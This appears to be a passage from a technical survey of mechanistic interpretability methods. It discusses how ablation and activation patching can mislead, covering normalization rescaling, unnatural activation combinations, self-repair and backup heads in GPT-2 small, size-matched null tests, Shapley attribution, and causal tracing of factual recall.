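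Ablating an ordinary attention head can have a milder version of this effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) considers a head in the last layer, whose output affects only the final residual stream. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what is left, including any evidence for the right answer. As a result, the measured damage is smaller than losing the head's output alone would cause.

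An experimenter can test for this by recording the normalization statistics in an intact run and reusing them in the ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did so in GPT-2 small while looking for backup heads, which contribute more once the main heads are removed. With the statistics frozen, the method separated known backup heads from other heads more accurately. Its AUC, the probability that a random backup head scores above a random other head, rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore weakened the separation, not created it. Ahmad and colleagues likewise attribute at most 4.5% of the downstream response they audited to renormalization. But their main intervention moves an activation towards its value on the partner prompt, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as removing a head does, so the figure may not apply to other ablations.

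### Normal values in impossible combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual values between two natural states often produces an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. More generally, they prove that every such swap stays within the natural set only if the set contains all combinations of the values its coordinates can take. If a dependence between coordinates rules out some combinations, resampling can therefore create unnatural states.

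They also show how a combination like this can mislead. Let the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

determine a network's answer, and suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. They always cancel, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ decide the answer. One input gives the state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ with $y = 1$, and another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ with $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The answer flips, and the experimenter credits $h_2$ with a decision that it never influences on natural inputs. The value 3 is normal for $h_2$, but not while $h_1$ is 1. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in real models, though weaker versions could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

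Ordinary patching also combines values from different prompts, since the patched component takes its value from one prompt and everything that bypasses it comes from another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study how much the result depends on this mixture. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output on prompt $x$ when the component has the value $m$, let $a$ and $a'$ be the clean and corrupted prompts, and let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be the component's values on them. The interaction effect is

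$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))\big]$$

The first bracket is the harm from corrupting the component in a clean run, and the second is the benefit from restoring it in a corrupted run. If the effects of the component and its surroundings add, the two are equal and the interaction is zero. Otherwise, the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the later layers curve.

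When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small towards their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. In the same model, corrupting heads and restoring them gave almost identical rankings on a grammar task whose prompts differ in one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). With random new names in the IOI sentences, the correlation fell to 0.509. Closely matched prompts therefore reduce this problem.

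However, a patch can be unnatural even when the interaction is small. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, corrupting $h_2$ changes $y$ from 1 to −1, and restoring it in the other input changes $y$ from −1 to 1. The interaction is exactly zero, but both patches create impossible states and would lead us to credit the wrong unit.

### A meaningless change of the same size

Another approach is to make an equally large but meaningless change at the same place and compare the damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses this test on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba mixers, which pass information along a sequence of image patches through a running state. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each type, and the paper tests every one.

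1. Replace the block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ over 256 reference images, as in ordinary mean ablation. This adds the change $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream.
2. Shuffle the channels (entries) of $\Delta$. A change of $(3, 0, -4)$ might become $(-4, 3, 0)$. The length is 5 either way, but the new direction has no particular relation to what the block computed.
3. Restore the block's original output and add the shuffled change at the same place. This is the size-matched null.
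4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten different shuffles, each fixed for all images, and average the resulting accuracy.
5. Subtract the accuracy under mean ablation from the accuracy under the null. Kousar and Zia call the difference the content effect, and it is positive if mean ablation does more harm than the meaningless change.

The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Removing one block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the nulls lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. For the block whose removal did the most damage, removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the shuffled change lowered it by 1.29. A standard analysis would rank this block as the most important in the model based on the removal result alone.

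Kousar and Zia also tried their test on two models that use only attention, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, to check that it could find a content effect.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean damage per block (points) | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Average content effect (points) | −0.016 | +0.071 | −0.108 |
| Largest content effect, either sign (points) | 0.19 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Blocks with a significant effect | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
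| Content share | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

The averages are close to zero in all three models because positive and negative effects cancel. Block by block, MambaVision-T differs from the others in having near-zero content effects, but this mostly reflects how little any one of its blocks matters. A block that causes only 0.1 points of damage when ablated can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also compute a content share, which compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage. For each block, they square the content effect and subtract its sampling variance, counting a negative result as zero. They add up the results, divide by the sum of the blocks' squared damage under mean ablation, and take the square root. By this measure, MambaVision-T (0.20) is about the same as Swin-T (0.24), and only DeiT-Small (0.91) stands out.

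Even DeiT-Small's content share of 0.91 is hard to interpret, because the calculation squares the content effect and so also counts cases where the shuffled null did more damage than mean ablation. In the first layer, the null did 10.1 points of damage and mean ablation only 1.4. Shuffling can itself create an out-of-distribution activation by moving large values into channels that are normally small. Based on the published per-layer figures, leaving out the first layer lowers the content share to about 0.46. Some layers still show a clear effect in the expected direction, the largest being 4.2 points in the second layer.

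Kousar and Zia built a second null to check whether the first was too harsh in MambaVision-T as well. The second null flips the sign of randomly chosen channels but keeps their magnitudes. The average content effect was again close to zero, at −0.005 points.

### What equal damage can and cannot establish

Mean ablation deletes a block's information, whereas the null keeps the block's output and adds an unusual change to it, so the two could do the same damage for different reasons. In the earlier example with 9 and 11, the correct final output is −1 or +1, and mean ablation makes it 0. The null reverses the change that mean ablation makes to the unit's output, so the unit outputs 8 or 12 and the final output is −2 or +2. The squared error is 1 in both cases, so the content effect is zero even though the unit determines the answer. Measuring whether the final output has the right sign would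 distinguish the two, because only the null preserves the sign.

The choice of output measure therefore matters. Kousar and Zia mainly used accuracy and the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes, and neither showed much of a content effect in MambaVision-T. The log-probability of the correct class showed an effect of up to about 0.1 in nearly every block. Since the rank barely changed, they conclude that individual blocks affect the model's confidence more than how it ranks the classes.

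The size of $\Delta$ may also partly reflect the block's importance. A block whose output varies more between images produces a larger $\Delta$, and some of that variation may be useful information. Matching the null to the size of $\Delta$ removes this part of the block's importance from the comparison. The test therefore shows only whether the direction of the change matters given its size, which is a narrower question than whether the block matters.

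Resample ablation was significantly harsher than mean ablation for seven of the 12 blocks and significantly gentler for none, even though it inserts a real output of the same block. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the size of the change. If a block's output has variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with the mean produces a change of typical size $\sigma$. Replacing it with an independent output produces a change with variance $2\sigma^2$ and typical size $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, which is about 41% larger. But a resampled output also carries information about the wrong image, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of size.

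Damage also depended on where the change entered. Changes of about the same relative size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block's position and by 0.08 points at one Mamba block's position. Within each stage of MambaVision, all Mamba blocks come before all attention blocks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

The choice of reference images could also hide a content effect. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels, the average content effect was +0.23 points with means computed at 384 pixels and −0.005 points with means computed at 224. The 224-pixel means added the same kind of unnatural change to both the ablation and the null.

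### Removing more at once

Kousar and Zia also removed all blocks of one type together. In MambaVision-T, performance fell by 3.9 points when they removed the six Mamba blocks and by 20.6 points when they removed the six attention blocks. Across three model sizes, the drop from joint removal was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone.

Changes in the same direction add up faster than unrelated ones, so a fair null for a group has to preserve how the changes line up. Kousar and Zia did this by applying the same shuffle to every block in a stage. These nulls did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their single-block effects. For the attention blocks of MambaVision-T, mean ablation did 12.8 points more damage than the matched null. The content that was nearly undetectable in single blocks is therefore easy to detect in the whole group, but it was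 much less clear in pairs of blocks. Mean ablation did significantly more damage than the matched null in only one of the four pairs that compounded most strongly.

They found the same pattern for a single mechanism. Mamba blocks adjust some of their internal parameters to the input. Fixing those parameters in one block lowered performance by at most 0.23 points, while fixing them in all six lowered it by 1.14. Removing only the parameters' dependence on the image eliminated 20–32% of the Mamba blocks' total contribution, depending on model size.

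In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) report that changing the extent of the ablation reversed the conclusion. Their model estimates from an ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They covered the left ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image, because a black patch would itself be a signal, and compared the effect with that of covering an equally large area elsewhere. The ventricle mattered no more than the control area (a ratio of 0.95) when they covered it only in the two frames that experts had annotated, but twice as much when they covered it in all 32. Because the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames, the first result does not imply that the model ignores it.

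Language model researchers have used simpler matched controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares removing chosen learned features with removing other features picked at random. Random features are added to the control set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the chosen features. Unlike a shuffled change, this control also deletes information.

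A control that matches only the number of parts removed is less reliable. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed a small Qwen model's attention layers and, for comparison, the same number of random layers. Random removal gave a mean perplexity about 66 times higher, but some random draws included early layers that are essential to the model. Almost any set of later layers would look unimportant compared with this control.

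### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Interpretability experiments often put models into unnatural states. Grant and colleagues compared natural activations in large language models with activations altered by three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding an activation from learned features, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions meant to hold a given variable and then swaps values along them. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other.

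But a distance doesn't show whether a conclusion is wrong. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to that input doesn't change the layer's output. A divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during the experiment. The distinction depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

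Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three hidden units is positive. On natural A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third is never active on any natural input. The experimenter takes an input of class B and adds the average difference between A and B states. The answer changes to A, as expected, but for one of the two B inputs, only the third unit is active after the addition. In that case, the answer comes from a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

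As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The answer is no longer A, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A inputs, and the network does not classify that average as A either. A mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural, so failing this check does not prove that an intervention used the wrong mechanism.

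Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. If a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$, the penalty measures how far the altered state is from the average of natural states with those values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In a synthetic task, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the directions learned with it also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they had no general method for telling the two apart.

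### Trying to detect the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026) looked for such a method in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The main obstacle is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the wrong reason, so they planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has units that stay at zero until a signal exceeds the highest level it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the model's normal behaviour does not change. If an intervention gives the expected answer but switching off the pathways reverses that answer, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

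Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. Measuring how far an altered activation was from natural ones did not identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions that used the planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the genuine mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can tip the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

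For their own test, they record the range of values that each MLP neuron later in the network takes on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, this test had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. Some of that success comes from the test's design, because for one type of pathway the test comes close to switching the pathway off.

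The harder case was a pathway that spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unnatural. Here the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before applying the limits raised the AUC to 0.73–0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, the AUC was still little better than chance in GPT-2 small (0.57) and no better than chance in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

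Interventions trained by an optimizer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on these pathways when the interventions pushed individual neurons out of range. In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not fix the problem when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions holding the genuine signal. These versions of DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of their remaining successes on the pronoun task still used the planted pathways.

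In the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons when Liu and Chen excluded only a few directions. The low figure for standard interventions is evidence that they rarely succeed by pushing individual neurons out of range. It is much weaker evidence that they avoid unnatural combinations of neuron values, because the same threshold caught 80–94% of the planted cases that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that did not.

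## Why can an important part look unimportant when it is removed?

Redundancy can make an important part look unimportant. If the network has another way to produce the same output, removing the part changes little, and a researcher may conclude that it does nothing. An unsuitable replacement value can cause the opposite error, making a part look more important than it is.

### Two small logic examples

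Of the two small networks from the earlier discussion of necessity and sufficiency, one gives the correct output if either part A or part B is clean, and the other does so only if both are. The table adds the case where the experimenter changes both parts, with 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

| Experiment | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one part in a clean run | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
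| Corrupt both parts in a clean run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Restore one part in a corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Restore both parts in a corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting redundant parts one at a time hides their importance, but restoring them one at a time reveals it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that OR structures, in which any one part is enough, can arise where heads work in parallel, and that AND structures, in which every part is needed, can arise where a later head depends on an earlier one. Zero and mean ablation can only remove a signal, so a study that applies them to one part at a time will miss OR structures.

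The interaction effect (the harm from corrupting a part minus the benefit from restoring it) is −1 for either part of the OR network and +1 for either part of the AND network. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that parts whose importance depends on the state of other parts seemed either to have no effect or to be more important than they were.

OR structures also make automated searches unstable. A search that deletes every part whose removal does no harm will delete A if it tests A first. B is then essential, so the search keeps it. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes circuits that are incomplete and that change from run to run to OR gates, and proposes combining corruption and restoration in one search. When the contributions of A and B simply add up, corrupting and restoring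 give the same answer and the problem doesn't arise.

### Direct and total effects

Redundancy in real models is rarely all-or-nothing, so researchers measure it by comparing two effects of the same ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to react. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its original value. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define them as

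$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(x)$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z',\, M = m(x))) - Y(x)$$

where $Z$ is the ablated part, $z'$ its replacement value, $M$ all the other parts and $m(x)$ their values in the intact run. The final residual stream is a sum, so a part's direct effect on a token's logit is easy to compute. One measures how far the part's output points along that token's direction, with the normalization held fixed.

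McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a part also deprives later parts of their input. Two toy cases show how this can happen. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the part under study and $f$ is a later part.

- Erasure: $f = -x$. The later part always cancels $x$, so $y$ is 0 whether or not $x$ is present.
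- Self-repair: $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and supplies the missing value when $x$ is gone, so $y$ never changes.

In both cases $x$ has a direct effect but no total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda, uses the gap between the two effects as its measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

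### Experiments on self-repair

The first well-documented case came from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check for copies they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified the heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

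*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured how the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for much of the model's resilience. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads (AUC 0.603).

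Wang and colleagues guessed that networks compensate for removed parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so rewards robustness. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each attention and MLP layer's output at the final token with activations from 15 other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while most of the others hardly changed. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

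Removing an entire layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore resampled single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to enough that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

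If later parts always repaired 70% of the damage from an ablation, ablation would still rank parts correctly, with every effect shrunk to 30% of its size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider that enough to find the main components. Rushing and Nanda add that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely hides them. Uneven repair is harder to deal with because it can change the ranking. For example, a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and 70% repair has a total effect of 0.3, so it ranks below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.4.

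### Three mechanisms

Part of the measured repair requires no reaction from any head or neuron. As described earlier, removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then amplifies what is left. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

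where $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes of the stream before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication, because the ratio is unstable and they had to cap it at 0 and 100% for each token.

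Later heads can also change what they do. The backup name movers write more of the correct name once the name movers are gone.

Finally, removing an important part can have a small effect because a later part stops suppressing its signal. Suppose an early part adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the indirect object identification (IOI) task to these two heads, and finds that the backup heads work in a qualitatively different way. Single neurons can also compensate for a removed head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head offset at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons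 compensate depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

These mechanisms call for different conclusions about location. When a backup head takes over, the total effect understates what the removed head did in the intact model. If instead a suppressor loses its target, no other part has replaced the removed one, so the total effect of $0.3x$ is its true net contribution and the direct effect of $x$ overstates it. An experimenter who sees only that the output changed little can't tell which case applies.

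### Is self-repair real or a product of the ablation?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. After finding the rescaling effect, they warned that other cases of self-repair might also be side effects of putting a model into states it never normally reaches. The ablation method affects the amount of self-repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the final stream shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. It is unclear why a network would learn to survive damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training steps occasionally break a part, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

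Still, generic disturbance doesn't explain the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, effect on the output and depth. Removing those sets did not help the method identify the backup heads. It ranked them with an AUC of about 0.40, compared with 0.94 when it removed the real name movers. Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated.

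Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is mostly an opposition that exists before anyone removes anything. On the dose scale described earlier (1 for an intact upstream unit, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the other prompt's value), they propose that a later unit $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the correct verdict at dose $\lambda$. Take a unit with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. In the intact model, it lowers the correct answer's lead by 2. At dose 0 it contributes nothing, so an ablation study records a gain of 2 and calls it repair, though the unit still follows the same rule. The formula also covers a backup head that already helps in the intact model and helps more as $\lambda$ falls.

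If a unit instead switched on only after a certain amount of damage, its response would be flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 in four instruction-tuned models. The lines predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well ($R^2$ 0.65 to 0.91 in each model). Of 81 downstream units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, all with negative slopes. The law could explain why self-repair looks so noisy, because a standard ablation gives each prompt a different dose.

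However, the four-model results come from one true-or-false task, which considered only units whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsity. Three of the ten IOI heads also did not fit the pattern. Even so, the figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are consistent with the same conclusion. The backups that the paper calls dormant already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew step by step as the experimenters removed more name movers.

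Similar evidence comes from entire layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary runs of five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 (−1 would be exact opposition). When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, some next layers, mostly early ones, began to push in the removed layer's direction. This looks more like the next layer replacing the missing output than just ceasing to oppose it, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that such an extreme change puts the model in an unnatural state. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't cause self-repair in the IOI circuit.

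These results suggest that the reactions are real properties of the network and that many of them are active before any ablation. The amount of repair an experimenter measures depends partly on the ablation used, and there is little evidence that networks learned these reactions as protection against damage.

### Removing parts together

The obvious remedy is to remove several parts at once. Let $d(K)$ be the damage from removing the set $K$. For two parts, the quantity of interest is

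$$d(\{A,B\}) - d(\{A\}) - d(\{B\})$$

which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND network. Joint damage greater than the sum of the separate damages is therefore a sign of redundancy. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied models trained on simple algorithmic tasks and found a group of early-layer parts whose joint removal did 14 times the damage that their separate removals predicted. The vision-model blocks discussed earlier compounded in the same way. An output measure with a threshold can produce the same sign without any redundancy, since accuracy may not move until the combined damage is large enough to change the answer.

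Ablating one part at a time can still detect some redundant parts. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), ablated heads in pairs and identified three as substitutes for one another. Two of the three had the strongest effects in their layer when ablated alone.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but removing pairs can miss a function that three heads can each perform alone. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of all sizes. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that removing any subset of it should give the same result in the circuit as in the full model. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave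 small discrepancies, but a greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this computation when the researcher already knows one set of important parts. It measures every other head's effect with that set present and again with it removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. If A is the known part of the OR network, B's effect grows from 0 to 1. The paper proves that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, so researchers don't have to measure each interaction separately. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of heads. But the method needs a good starting set, and it worked less well elsewhere. Over 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured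 repair.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, need no starting set. The idea is to add the parts one at a time in a random order and credit each part with the improvement it brings when it joins. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide a classifier's prediction among attention heads, gives the formula as

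$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}) - f(P_k^{\pi})\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ runs over all orders, $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $k$, and $f$ is the performance with only the listed parts present.

Suppose a model gives the right answer only if part C and at least one of parts A and B are present. The three parts have six possible orders.

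| Order of adding | Part that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The Shapley values give C 4/6 of the credit and A and B 1/6 each, which adds up to the full performance. Ablating one part at a time in the intact model would show an effect of 1 for C and 0 for A and B, even though A and B also matter.

Shapley values don't reveal how the parts work together. When parts are added one at a time, the first gets the credit in the two-part OR network, and the second gets it in the AND network. Averaged over both orders, A and B receive 1/2 each in either network. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore also examines redundancy and cooperation between parts. For ten IOI heads under mean ablation, the most redundant pair was an induction head and a duplicate-token head. This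 fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that both kinds of head signal that a name has occurred before. The computation took about 21 minutes on one CPU, but ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, and each further head doubles the number.

For larger networks, researchers have to estimate the averages from a sample of orders. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses adaptive sampling to score every neuron in a network. Sampling reduces the computation, but Shapley values still depend heavily on how the model behaves with many parts ablated, because in a random order, on average half of the other parts are missing when a given part is added. Out-of-distribution activations are a particular concern when so many parts are missing.

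## How much do the prompts and the output measure change the answer?

A patching experiment needs a pair of prompts and a number that summarizes the model's output. Changing either can flatten a sharp peak in the results or move it to a different part of the network. The best-documented example is factual recall, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

### Causal tracing

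The debate began when Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Their method, causal tracing, uses the three runs described earlier, but corrupts the prompt with noise instead of changing a word. They added Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one activation at a time and recorded how far the probability rose.

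Restoring the residual stream near the end of the prompt in the last layers had a large effect, as expected. Surprisingly, restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the end of "Space Needle") also had a large effect. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

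Meng and colleagues also restored the stream while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This difference did not appear when they held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject when they process its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

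Their appendix contains some exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was not "Electric". The best layers also varied by prompt. Choosing the best run of MLP layers for each prompt brought the probability back to 23.6% on average, while using the best single position and layer range for all prompts brought it back to only 15.0%. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the maximum of many noisy measurements is higher than a typical one.

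Other kinds of noise produced similar maps with smaller effects. The tests used only noise and never replaced the subject with a different real one.

### Noise or a matched subject

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a factual prompt, adding noise to it and replacing it with another subject. They built 145 pairs of prompts whose subjects have the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise. The contrast appeared with both probability and logit difference as the output measure.

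Part of the difference may come from what each corruption removes. The Colosseum is also a famous European landmark, so patching between the two prompts makes a layer look important only if it carries information that distinguishes them. Noise can destroy everything about the subject, including the fact that it is a landmark, so a layer looks important if restoring it brings back any of that information.

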